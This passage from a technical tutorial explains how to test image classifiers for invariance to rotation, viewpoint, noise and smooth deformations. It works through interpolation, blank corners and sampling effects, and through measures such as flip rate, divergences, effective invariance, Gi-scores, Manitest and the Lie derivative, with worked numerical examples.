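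0.75 × 0.6 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.5,

since the two bottom pixels are 0. The first method leaves jagged edges, and the second blurs.

A classifier's accuracy on rotated images can depend on the interpolation method. In *Training or Architecture?* (2021), accuracy under the worst rotation differed by more than 20% between methods. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports differences of more than 15% even for bird photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, where each pixel is a smaller part of the object than in small pictures. In both papers, networks trained to resist bilinear rotations remained vulnerable to nearest-neighbour ones. A rotation test should therefore use at least two interpolation methods.

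Rotation also leaves blank corners. If a square frame stays in place while the picture turns by an angle t of up to 90 degrees about its centre, the picture still covers this share of the frame:

2 / (1 + sin t + cos t).

In a frame with sides of length 1, the turned picture leaves a blank right-angled triangle in each corner, and its own four corners stick out as triangles of the same size. If the longest side of each triangle is h, the other two are h sin t and h cos t. These three lengths add up to one side of the frame, so h = 1/(1 + sin t + cos t). The four blank triangles have a total area of 2h² sin t cos t, and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. A turn of 10 degrees leaves about 7% of the frame blank, 30 degrees about 15%, and 45 degrees about 17%. The same share of the original picture falls outside the frame.

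Every way of dealing with the corners changes something else.

| Treatment | Side effect |
|---|---|
| Fill the corners with black | The black area depends on the angle |
| Fill them with a mirror image of the picture | Parts of the object may appear twice |
| Add a wide border before turning | The picture covers only half of the new frame |
| Cut out the largest upright square without blanks | Keeps 75% of the area at 10 degrees and 50% at 45, then enlarges it to fill the frame |
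| Keep only the central circle | Always loses 21% of the picture |

To keep a rotated picture whole, the border has to be (√2 − 1)/2 of the picture's width on each side, or about 21%, according to *Analysis of convolutional neural network image classifiers in a rotationally symmetric model* (2022). *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used such a border (a "black canvas") to check whether networks failed on rotated and shifted pictures only because parts of the pictures were missing. The networks failed even when the whole picture was visible.

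The upright square avoids blanks, but it makes the object 16% larger at 10 degrees and 41% larger at 45, so a rotation test becomes partly a test of size. The circle keeps the visible area the same at every angle, which is why *Compensating for Large In-Plane Rotations in Natural Images* (2016) recommends it for large rotations. *TSS* (2020), which describes a method for proving that a transformation won't change a classifier's predictions, blacks out everything beyond the circle after each rotation. The classifier then receives the same input however the corners were filled, so a guarantee for one filling holds for all.

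Some objects can be rotated without losing anything important from the corners of the picture. To find them, *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) rotates each picture by 45 degrees, fills the corners by extending the picture outwards, and computes the mean squared difference between the filled pixels and the original corners. The difference is small when the background is plain and large when the object reaches into the corners. The researchers set the threshold by hand and used the formula only to shortlist classes, which they then inspected.

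A rotated photograph keeps traces of the rotation even after a careful crop. JPEG compresses photographs in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid after decoding, and this grid turns with the picture. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, found that networks trained to estimate a photograph's angle had learned to use the grid. He tested one network on rotated noise textures, which have no upright position. Random guesses would be within 5 degrees of the true angle 11% of the time, ignoring whole quarter turns. The network's estimates were that close 13% of the time when the textures had no grid and 96% of the time when they had a strong one.

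The result shows that networks can learn a signal added by software rotation, but these networks estimated angles, so it does not show that object classifiers use the grid. To counter this signal, Woehrer re-saved every training picture as a JPEG after rotating it, which adds an upright grid, and varied the interpolation method. In an invariance test, the unrotated originals should be re-saved in the same way. Another check is to rotate a picture by 10 degrees and back. If the prediction changes although the dog is upright, the processing caused the change. Two rotations blur the picture more than one, so this check overstates the effect of a single rotation.

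Quarter turns of a square picture avoid both interpolation and blank corners, so some studies use only quarter turns. However, 90 degrees is a much larger tilt than most photographs have.

### Perspective and real changes of viewpoint

A poster photographed from one side looks smaller towards its far edge. A homography, which is a 3-by-3 matrix, imitates this. Multiplying the matrix by the column (x, y, 1) gives three numbers (X, Y, W), and the point (x, y) moves to (X/W, Y/W). If the matrix has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.001, 0, 1), the point (200, 100) gives X = 200, Y = 100 and W = 0.001 × 200 + 1 = 1.2, so it moves to (200/1.2, 100/1.2), or about (166.7, 83.3).

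The point (400, 100) has W = 1.4 and moves to about (285.7, 71.4). The first 200 pixels of width therefore shrink to 167 and the next 200 to 119, which makes the right-hand side seem to recede. If the bottom row is (0, 0, 1), W is always 1, and the homography can only shift, turn, scale and slant the image.

For a flat object, a homography gives the view from another camera position, apart from lighting and fine detail. It also gives the new view of any scene if the camera rotates in place. It fails when the camera moves around a three-dimensional object, such as a dog.

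One reason is parallax, which makes near things move further across the picture than distant things when the camera moves. If the lens has a focal length of 500 pixels and the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways, a snout one metre away moves by 500 × 0.1 / 1 = 50 pixels and a tail two metres away moves by 25. A homography does not depend on the distance to each object. The other reason is that a moving camera reveals surfaces that were hidden. A photograph of a dog's face has no pixels for its hind legs, so warping it cannot produce them and only shows how a flat print of the photograph would look from another angle.

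This also changes what g means in f(gx) = f(x). A homography acts on the picture, whereas a change of viewpoint acts on the object or the camera, and the original picture does not determine the new one. For example, a cardboard dog and a real dog can look identical from the front but quite different from the side. The orbit therefore depends on the object, and the tester has to collect pictures of that object from other viewpoints.

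*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test pictures based on psychology experiments, separates the two kinds of change. One set contains line drawings shifted, scaled and rotated in the plane. Another shows objects from different directions around and above them.

Rendering is one way to get such views. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses a library of about 46,000 3D models in 1,156 categories and renders each object from up to 60 viewpoints in the upper hemisphere. The researchers offset the views by 10 degrees because an aligned view can hide an object's depth. Rendering gives exact control of the angle, but the images may not look like the photographs the classifier was trained on. If the classifier gets an unrotated rendering wrong, that suggests the problem is the rendering style rather than the viewpoint.

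Real multi-view photographs avoid this problem but give the experimenter less control. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) uses both rendered images and photographs. Its rendered set has 8,200 household objects with 72 views each, in steps of 5 degrees. Its photographic set, CO3D, has 1.5 million pictures of about 19,000 objects, taken from videos that paid volunteers filmed while walking around the objects. The camera's height and the light also vary in the rendered set, so a change in the predicted class between two of its views may not be due to the angle.

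The selection of videos affects the flip rate too. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* also draws on CO3D, but concentrates on videos in which the viewpoint changes enough to cause classification errors. This suits its purpose of testing a method for repairing such errors, but a flip rate from those videos would overstate how often ordinary viewpoints cause errors. Each view still needs a label check, because a mug with its handle out of sight could look like a beaker.

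### Noise and smooth deformations

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every brightness value. If the numbers have standard deviation σ and the picture has N values, the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) is close to σ√N. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so σ = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 gives a length of about 19.4. Dividing the noise by its own length and multiplying by r makes the length exactly r. Limiting the resulting brightnesses to the range 0 to 1 then makes the change slightly smaller.

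Smooth deformations move pixels instead, as if the picture were on a rubber sheet. Petrini, Favero and colleagues, in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, give a recipe for drawing them at random. Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical position, each from 0 to 1. The horizontal displacement at (u, v) is

Σ Cᵢⱼ sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

where i and j are positive whole numbers with i² + j² ≤ c². Each Cᵢⱼ is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical displacement is a second, independent sum of the same form. All the sines are zero at the edges, so the frame stays in place and no corners go blank.

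The two settings have separate effects. The cut-off c determines how fine the ripples can be, and T, called the temperature, determines how strong they are. For a picture n pixels wide, the typical displacement δ at the centre, in pixels, follows approximately from

δ² = (π/4) n² T ln c.

With n = 320, c = 3 and T = 0.00001, this gives δ of about 0.94, or roughly one pixel.

T has an upper and a lower limit. If T is too high, the sheet folds over itself and pieces of the picture break apart. To avoid this, T must stay far below about 0.26/c², which is 0.029 for c = 3. If T is so low that pixels move much less than their own width, the result depends mainly on the interpolation method. Petrini and colleagues found that this dependence disappeared at a displacement of about one pixel, so they used that value. They also matched the length of their noise to the average length of the change the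 deformations caused, so a network's reactions to the two can be compared.

Fawzi and Frossard, in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, use a coarser deformation. They divide the picture into cells with a regular grid, move each grid point at random, and stretch and slant the cells to fit. Neither method takes into account where the object is. A one-pixel ripple can hardly change a dog into something else, but it could close the gap that distinguishes a small printed c from an o.

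### Range, severity and overlap with training

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to about 10% of the picture's width so that the results would still look similar to the originals. This rule is reasonable, but it relied on the researchers' own judgement of similarity. Researchers can set a firmer limit by having annotators label images as the transformation is strengthened in steps, and stopping before their accuracy falls below their accuracy on the originals. The intended use may justify a narrower range, since a classifier for a camera fixed to a wall doesn't need to be tested at 30 degrees.

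Within the range, mild changes are usually more common than severe ones. Fawzi and Frossard therefore draw the strength of each change from a probability distribution that makes mild changes more likely, and they repeat the test with mild, medium and severe versions of that distribution. For one small network on handwritten digits, the average confidence in the right class was 0.90 in the mild version and 0.30 in the severe one. A single figure for "robustness to deformation" would hide this difference, so results should include the range and preferably cover several strengths.

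They also calculate how many pictures such a test needs. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over M randomly drawn pictures, the error is at most t with probability 1 − δ (here δ is a small probability, not a displacement) if

M ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

An error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability requires 738 pictures. Fawzi and Frossard add that if the range is the same for every picture, the number of pictures, M, can be replaced by the total number of transformed pictures. This can't be right in general, because 738 tilts of a single dog provide no information about other dogs. More transformations help to measure each picture's score, but a better estimate of the average over pictures requires more pictures.

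The last decision is whether to test with the same transformations used in training. Many training procedures include random crops and mirror images, so a classifier may already have seen thousands of examples of the changes used in a crop or mirror test. Passing such a test shows that the training worked on new pictures, but, as with networks trained on rotated copies, it is weaker evidence that the classifier has learned the class.

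Engstrom and colleagues trained some networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees and others on rotations of up to 40, and tested all of them at up to 30, so the tests included no angle outside either training range. Testing the first group between 30 and 45 degrees would show whether its invariance extends beyond 30. Another option is to rotate only some classes in training and test on rotated images of the others.

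Small details can decide whether a test matches the training. In the same study, networks trained on rotated images with black corners lost a significant amount of accuracy when tested at the same angles with mirrored corners, and vice versa. Part of their apparent tolerance of rotation therefore depended on the kind of corner they had seen in training. Networks trained on both kinds did about as well on each as networks trained on that kind alone.

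The changes made to a downloaded classifier's training images may be unknown. Smooth deformations are then a safer choice than shifts, crops or mirror images, because Petrini and colleagues list only the last three as standard training changes.

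## Measuring how much the predictions respond

Suppose a classifier with three classes receives a photograph of a dog and its three quarter turns, and gives these probabilities:

| Version | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | dog |
| 90° | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | dog |
| 180° | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | dog |
| 270° | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | wolf |

The predicted class stays the same after two of the three rotations, but the probability of "dog" drops every time. Some measures count only changes in the predicted class, while others also count drops in probability, so which of two classifiers looks more invariant can depend on the measure.

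### Counting changed predictions

Let ŷ(x) be the predicted class for picture x. For N pictures and M transformations of each,

flip rate = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ŷ(gⱼxᵢ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The dog photograph has a flip rate of 1/3 and, if the turns are drawn at random, a consistency of 2/3. These measures need only predicted classes, so they also work for a vision-language model that answers in words. The flip rate is usually the best one to report first, because it puts a lower limit on the number of errors.

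This formula compares each version with the original. If you compare every pair of versions instead, the result is 1/2, because three of the six pairs disagree. Comparing pairs makes more sense for aerial photographs, which have no natural upright position. The two figures can differ a lot, so a report should state which comparison it used.

Worst-case robustness is the share of pictures whose predicted class survives every transformation in the set:

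(1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ 1[ŷ(gⱼxᵢ) = ŷ(xᵢ)].

The dog photograph fails because a single changed prediction counts as failure. This measure suits applications where one failure does harm or where an opponent can choose the angle. It treats a picture whose prediction changes in one of 100 rotations the same as one whose prediction changes in all of them, and its result depends heavily on how many variants the tester tries.

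The entropy of the answers treats all versions equally. If q_c is the share of versions with predicted class c, the entropy is

−Σ q_c ln q_c,

leaving out classes that never occur. Here the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.56. It is 0 when all versions get the same answer. Entropy also shows whether the wrong answers agree with each other. The answers "dog, dog, wolf, wolf" and "dog, dog, wolf, cat" both have a flip rate of 2/3 if the original comes first, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04. It is a good choice when the original has no special status or when there are many classes to confuse.

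### Comparing probabilities and logits

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c ln(p_c / q_c).

It is zero only if p and q are identical. For the original and the 270° version it is

0.80 ln(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.54.

Swapping the two gives 0.61, so a report has to state the direction. KL is also infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that p considers possible. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each output with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

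JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. For the 270° version, m is (0.55, 0.375, 0.075) and JS is 0.14. Both divergences need the full set of probabilities. They suit cases where someone uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which pictures to send to a human.

The distance between logits is calculated from the scores before softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it makes sense to subtract the average logit from each set first. The distance is then the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two sets. The logarithms of the probabilities can be used instead of the logits, since the two differ only by a constant. After subtracting the averages, the values are (1.48, −0.19, −1.29) for the original and (0.14, 0.83, −0.96) for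 the 270° version, and the distance between them is 1.72.

Logits can show changes that barely appear in the softmax probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits can fall from 12 to 7 while the confidence stays above 0.999. But doubling a network's logits also doubles the distance between its logits for the original and transformed inputs, without changing the classes it predicts. Logit distances are therefore better for comparing transformations on one network than for comparing networks.

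Effective invariance (EI) comes from Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*. If p̂ is the confidence on the original and p̂ₜ the confidence on the transformed picture,

EI = √(p̂ₜ p̂) if the predicted class is the same, and 0 otherwise.

The scores for the three turns are √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.69, √(0.40 × 0.80) = 0.57 and 0, so the mean is 0.42. EI requires only the predicted class and its confidence, which some services provide even when they withhold the other probabilities.

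Kvinge and colleagues compare each version with the average over the orbit instead of with the original. For a group G with |G| members, the average output is f̂(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), and the deviation for one picture is

(1/|G|) Σ m(f(gx), f̂(x)),

where m is any suitable distance (for probabilities they use KL). They then average over pictures. In the example, f̂(x) is (0.525, 0.35, 0.125). The deviations of the four versions from it are 0.16, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.13, with a mean of 0.09. The original is the furthest from the average.

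With KL, this deviation equals the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs, here about 0.97 − 0.87. It therefore measures disagreement between versions and leaves out uncertainty they share. The formula works well when all versions have equal status and you want to use the same measure for features and probabilities. For features, Kvinge and colleagues also divide by the typical distance between different pictures, so that a network doesn't score well just by giving all pictures similar features.

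| Measure | 90° | 180° | 270° | Whole photograph | Value if no output changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| KL from original | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0 |
| JS | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Logit distance | 0.80 | 1.66 | 1.72 | 1.39 | 0 |
| EI | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| KL from orbit average | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 (with original) | 0 |

By logit distance, the 180° and 270° versions are almost equally far from the original, although only one of them changes the predicted class.

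### When the measures disagree

Deng and colleagues argue for EI using four pairs of outputs for which EI and JS give conflicting results. In two pairs, the predicted class stays the same. One of these pairs has high confidence, with an EI of 0.630 and a JS of 0.076, and the other has low confidence, with an EI of 0.112 and a JS of 0.019. High EI and low JS both indicate invariance, so the confident pair is the more invariant of the two by EI but the less invariant by JS. In the other two pairs, the predicted class changes and EI is 0, but JS is still low for one of them because both outputs are almost flat.

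The value 0.112 doesn't fit the formula. The illustration has four classes, so the highest probability is at least 0.25, and EI cannot be lower than that when the predictions agree. The value would fit if EI were the product of the two confidences without the square root. The ranking is the same either way.

The same disagreement can reverse the order of two classifiers:

| Classifier | Original | Transformed | Flip | JS | EI |
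|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.33, 0.36, 0.31 | yes | 0.0007 | 0 |
| Q | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | no | 0.097 | 0.75 |

Ranking P above Q by JS is correct if the question is whether the probabilities satisfy f(gx) = f(x), because P's probabilities hardly change and Q's change a lot. Deng and colleagues regard a ranking like this as a mistake. Q is better at keeping the predicted class the same, and the flip rate is enough to show that.

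EI combines invariance with confidence. A classifier that gives (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for every version of a picture is perfectly invariant, but its EI is only 0.40. Doubling all the logits in the dog example changes no predicted class but raises the mean EI from 0.42 to 0.51, so an overconfident classifier gets a better score. Deng and colleagues wanted a score that follows accuracy on unlabelled pictures, and including confidence may help with that, but it is a drawback for measuring invariance alone.

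They also compare EI with a score that is 1 − |p̂ₜ − p̂| if the predicted class stays the same and 0 otherwise. The constant classifier with confidence 0.40 gets the maximum score of 1, and the dog photograph gets 0.80, 0.60 and 0, with a mean of 0.47. This score suits a tester who has only confidences and doesn't want to reward high confidence.

Another measure on their list is the change in accuracy when all test pictures are transformed. It needs labels, and it can miss changes in predictions that cancel out. If the predictions for 10 of 100 pictures go from right to wrong and those for 10 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although at least 20 predictions have changed.

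### Response curves and the Gi-score

A response curve shows how strong a transformation has to be before it causes errors. It plots the classifier's accuracy on the same pictures at a series of evenly spaced strengths. If the pictures have no labels, it plots consistency instead.

In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues draw such curves from a sample of the training pictures. They rotate the small photographs of CIFAR-10 through the full circle, but rotate house numbers by at most 90 degrees either way, because a digit classifier should not be invariant to every rotation.

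They summarise the curve with the Gi-score, named after the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Rescale the strength α to run from 0 to 1, and let A(α) be the accuracy at strength α. The cumulative curve is

C(α) = ∫₀^α A(s) ds.

An ideal network has an accuracy of 1 at every strength, so its cumulative curve is the straight line C(α) = α. The Gi-score is the area between this line and the network's own curve, divided by the area under the line:

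Gi = ∫₀¹ (α − C(α)) dα / ∫₀¹ α dα.

The denominator is 1/2, and a lower score is better. Suppose a network's accuracy is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4 at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives C(0.5) = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and C(1) = 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The area under the cumulative curve, again with straight lines, is 0.1125 + 0.30 = 0.4125, so Gi = (0.5 − 0.4125)/0.5 = 0.175. A network with accuracies of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 has a Gi-score of 0.275. A test at full strength alone would rate the two networks equal. (Three points keep the arithmetic short, but a real curve needs more.)

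The accuracy at strength s contributes to C(α) for every α above s, so the formula can also be written as

Gi = 2 ∫₀¹ (1 − s)(1 − A(s)) ds.

The score is thus a weighted average of the error rate, with weights that fall steadily from 2 at the start of the range to 0 at the end. This weighting makes sense if the range starts at no change, because errors under mild transformations then count most. But Schiff and colleagues also use ranges that run from a large rotation in one direction to a large rotation in the other, so the largest rotation in the first direction gets the most weight and the largest in the second gets none. Reversing the accuracies in the example to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 raises the score from 0.175 to 0.325, although the network is no less invariant. It is safer to compute the score separately for each direction, starting from no rotation.

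The related Pal-score divides the area under the cumulative curve for the top 60% of strengths by the area for the bottom 10%. Schiff and colleagues leave it out for two-sided ranges, because it suits curves that fall steadily. *Gi and Pal Scores* (2021), their first paper on the scores, defined the Gi-score as the area between the curves. The later version divides this by the area under the ideal line, which is 0.125 if α runs from 0 to 0.5, so the earlier score is an eighth of the later one. Both papers propose the scores mainly for predicting how much accuracy a network loses on new pictures.

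A shift has a direction as well as a size, so the response to shifts is a map rather than a curve. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) shifts each picture by −10 to 10 pixels along each axis, in all 441 combinations, and records how similar the output is to the output for the unshifted picture. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced these maps, also averages over all shifts of the same length to get a curve. The curve makes networks easier to compare, but most of the paper's maps were uneven, so the average hides directions in which a network is especially weak.

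### The smallest change that flips the prediction

You can also measure how much you must transform a picture before the predicted class changes. If you only rotate the picture, the measure is an angle. If you also shift and resize it, you need a common unit to compare, for example, a 10-degree rotation with a 3-pixel shift.

Direct pixel distance between the two pictures is a poor measure of how large the transformation is. Take a row of pixels with a single bright dot, 1 0 0 0 0. Moving the dot by one, two or three pixels always gives a distance of √2 ≈ 1.41 from the original, because the old and new dots don't overlap. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses path length instead. It treats each version of a picture as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Together, the versions form a curved surface, and the path length is the length of the shortest route along it between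 the two pictures. In practice, you move the picture in small steps and add up the pixel distances. Each one-pixel step of the dot adds 1.41, so the three shifts have path lengths of 1.41, 2.83 and 4.24.

The invariance score of a picture is then

min d(x, gx) / ‖x‖ over all g with ŷ(gx) ≠ ŷ(x),

where d is the path length and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared brightnesses. Dividing by ‖x‖ stops bright pictures from scoring higher merely because their pixels change more. A score of 1 means that the shortest route to a different prediction is as long as the distance from a black picture to the original.

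Manitest finds this minimum with Fast Marching, which works outwards from the original through a grid of transformations. Suppose the grid combines rotations with changes of size, and that near the original, one rotation step has a length of 0.3 and one enlarging step a length of 0.4, both already divided by ‖x‖. Suppose also that the two steps change the picture in unrelated ways.

1. Give the original a distance of 0 and every other grid point an infinite distance.
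2. Fix the original's distance and update its neighbours. One turning step gets 0.3 and one enlarging step gets 0.4.
3. Fix the unfixed point with the smallest distance, which is the turn at 0.3, and run the classifier on it. The prediction is still "dog", so update its neighbours. The combination of a turn and an enlargement gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
4. Fix the enlargement at 0.4. The prediction is again "dog". The combination now lies next to two fixed points, so the method also considers routes that cross the line between them, and its distance falls to 0.60.
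5. Fix the combination at 0.60. If the prediction is now "wolf", stop. The score is 0.60.

The grid also contains rotations in the opposite direction and reductions in size, which the method likewise checks from nearest to farthest. The first flip it finds is therefore the nearest one on the grid, to the extent that its distances are accurate. The coarse grid overstates the distance to the combination, which is actually √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. Fawzi and Frossard use steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and a tenth of the size.

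They computed average scores for four classifiers of handwritten digits, combining shifts, rotations and changes of size:

| Classifier | Test error | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 8.4% | 0.6 |
| Support vector machine with curved class borders | 1.4% | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.5 |
| Scattering classifier, with fixed filters designed for invariance | 0.8% | 1.6 |

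Data augmentation raised the second support vector machine's score by around 50%, putting it above the convolutional network, which was trained without augmentation. Nothing in the support vector machine's design helps with shifts or rotations, so the gain came from the data.

On CIFAR-10, Fawzi and Frossard tested convolutional networks with one, two and three layers, whose error rates were 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. The invariance score rose with depth, and it rose strongly between two layers and three although the error rate hardly fell, so accuracy and invariance can improve at different rates. Even for the three-layer network, the transformation that changed the predicted class of a typical picture was hardly visible. These networks are tiny by current standards, so their scores can't be used to predict those of larger ones.

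The method does not check whether the true class has changed, so someone should look at the flipped pictures, especially those with high scores. The path length is also hard to visualize, so it helps to report the angle, shift and size of typical flips alongside it.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes Manitest impractical for more than a few. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the grid with a search called ManiFool. At each step, ManiFool uses the network's gradients to find a pixel change that would narrow the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's. It keeps only the part of that change that a small transformation can produce, applies the transformation and runs the classifier again. It repeats these steps until the prediction changes. ManiFool runs this search for each of the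 most probable rival classes and keeps the smallest transformation it finds. Because it needs the gradients, it doesn't work through a service that returns only predictions.

| Transformations of digits | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotations | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Shifts, rotations and changes of size | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

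ManiFool's scores are slightly higher because it finds a small transformation that changes the prediction, but not always the smallest. The scores therefore tend to overstate invariance, by up to 9% in this test.

This speed let Kanbak and colleagues test ImageNet networks on 5,000 photographs. They also measured a random version of the score, the path length at which half of randomly drawn transformations change the prediction. Within a family of networks, deeper networks had higher scores on both measures, but the measures did not always rank different families in the same order. The deeper ResNets did better than the VGG networks, another convolutional family, against random transformations, but did not have the same lead against the worst-case transformations found by search.

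The smallest transformations that change a prediction can also serve as training data. After one extra round of training on pictures that ManiFool had transformed, a CIFAR-10 network's average score rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An extra round on randomly transformed pictures raised it to 1.55, and one on untransformed pictures gave 1.10.

### The Lie derivative for very small changes

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output begins to change when a transformation starts. Let gₜ be a turn by the angle t. For a function that should be invariant, the Lie derivative at picture x is

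Lf(x) = d/dt f(gₜx) at t = 0.

For a function that should be equivariant, such as a layer that outputs a map, one first transforms the output back by t so that only the unwanted change remains. The local equivariance error is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖²/K over images, where K is the number of outputs.

Suppose rotating a picture by t degrees changes two logits from (2, 0) to about (2 − 0.05t, 0.02t). The derivative is (−0.05, 0.02), and the error for this picture is the mean of the squared derivatives, (0.0025 + 0.0004)/2 = 0.00145. Measuring angles in radians would multiply the error by about 3,280, so values are comparable only if they use the same units. The calculation requires a differentiable network, but no labels or chosen range of angles.

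Its main advantage over whole-pixel shifts is that it detects an effect called aliasing. For example, a striped pattern with seven cycles across a picture eight pixels wide has the same brightness at each pixel as a pattern with one cycle. If the seven-cycle pattern moves a quarter of a pixel to the right, the one-cycle pattern in the pixels moves 1.75 pixels to the left. If the seven-cycle pattern moves a whole pixel to the right, the one-cycle pattern moves seven pixels to the left. Because the one-cycle pattern repeats every eight pixels, this is the same as moving one pixel to the right, so the error disappears.

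Such fine patterns arise inside networks because activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, add detail that the grid is too coarse to hold. Gruver and colleagues argue that whole-pixel shifts do not reveal any aliasing. That is right for activation functions but too strong for layers that subsample, where a one-pixel shift of the input can become a half-pixel shift of the output. This partly explains the one-pixel flips that Azulay and Weiss found.

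The Lie derivative also follows the chain rule, so it splits into contributions from each layer. A layer's contribution is its own error multiplied by how much later layers amplify or weaken it. This helps an engineer decide which layer to repair. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) has a similar purpose but uses the variance of single activations under larger transformations. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) adapts the local equivariance error to networks that should work at any sampling frequency.

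A derivative describes only the effect of very small changes to the original image. If the confidence after a turn of t degrees is 0.95 − 0.002t², the derivative at t = 0 is zero, yet the confidence falls to 0.50 at 15 degrees. This could easily happen with a network that learned from upright photographs, since its confidence may be highest when the dog is upright. *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild* (2016) tested a similar linear estimate of sensitivity and found it quite accurate for small disturbances but less accurate for strong noise. Gruver and colleagues, however, obtained similar trends across their 410 networks with shifts of up to 10 pixels. The derivative is therefore a reasonable tool for comparing networks and finding faulty layers, but a claim about 15-degree tilts has to be tested on images tilted that far.

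### How many variants and how many pictures

If each variant flips the prediction with probability p, and flips are independent, the probability that at least one of n variants flips it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02, the chance that at least one variant flips the prediction is 18% for 10 variants and 87% for 100, if flips are independent. A classifier can therefore go from robust to fragile in the worst-case test just because the tester tried more angles. Real flips are not independent, because some pictures are closer than others to the border between two classes. The last column below shows the result if predictions flip with probability 0.2 per variant for a tenth of the pictures and never flip for the rest, which keeps the average flip rate at 2%.

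| Variants per picture | Pictures with a flip, all equally prone | Pictures with a flip, only a tenth prone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The tester can plot the share of pictures whose prediction flips against n. If the curve levels off, more variants of the same kind will add little. If it is still rising, the worst-case figure is only an upper limit on robustness over the full range. A small set of variants, such as the three quarter turns, avoids this problem because the tester can try them all. Two classifiers are comparable only if they are tested on the same variants.

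*Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) reports the probability that a one-pixel shift changes the predicted class, and the probability that at least one of the eight possible one-pixel shifts, including diagonal ones, does. If the first is 2%, the second must be between 2% and 16%, and it would be about 15% if the changes were independent. Together, the two figures show how far the changes are concentrated in a few pictures.

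The dependence also affects the margin of error. Suppose you test 200 pictures with 50 variants each and 10% of the 10,000 predictions flip. Treating the predictions as independent gives a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/10,000) = 0.003 and a 95% interval of about 9.4% to 10.6%. But if 20 pictures flip under every variant and 180 never flip, you have only 200 independent outcomes. The standard error is then √(0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.021, and the interval is about 6% to 14%.

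Most tests fall between these extremes. If r is the flip rate and ρ is the correlation between flips of two variants of the same picture, the squared standard error is approximately

r(1 − r)/(NM) × (1 + (M − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the interval in the example is about 7.7% to 12.3%. Increasing M cannot bring the squared error below r(1 − r)ρ/N, so beyond a certain point only adding more pictures reduces it much.

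You can get the interval right without estimating ρ. One way is to compute one score per picture, such as its flip rate or mean EI, and divide the standard deviation of these scores by √N to get the standard error. Another is the bootstrap, which draws N pictures at random with replacement, keeps all the variants of each, recalculates the measure, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If several photographs show the same dog, the bootstrap should draw dogs instead of photographs and keep all the photographs of each dog. You can compare two classifiers by running both on the same variants, subtracting their scores picture by picture, and computing the interval for the differences.

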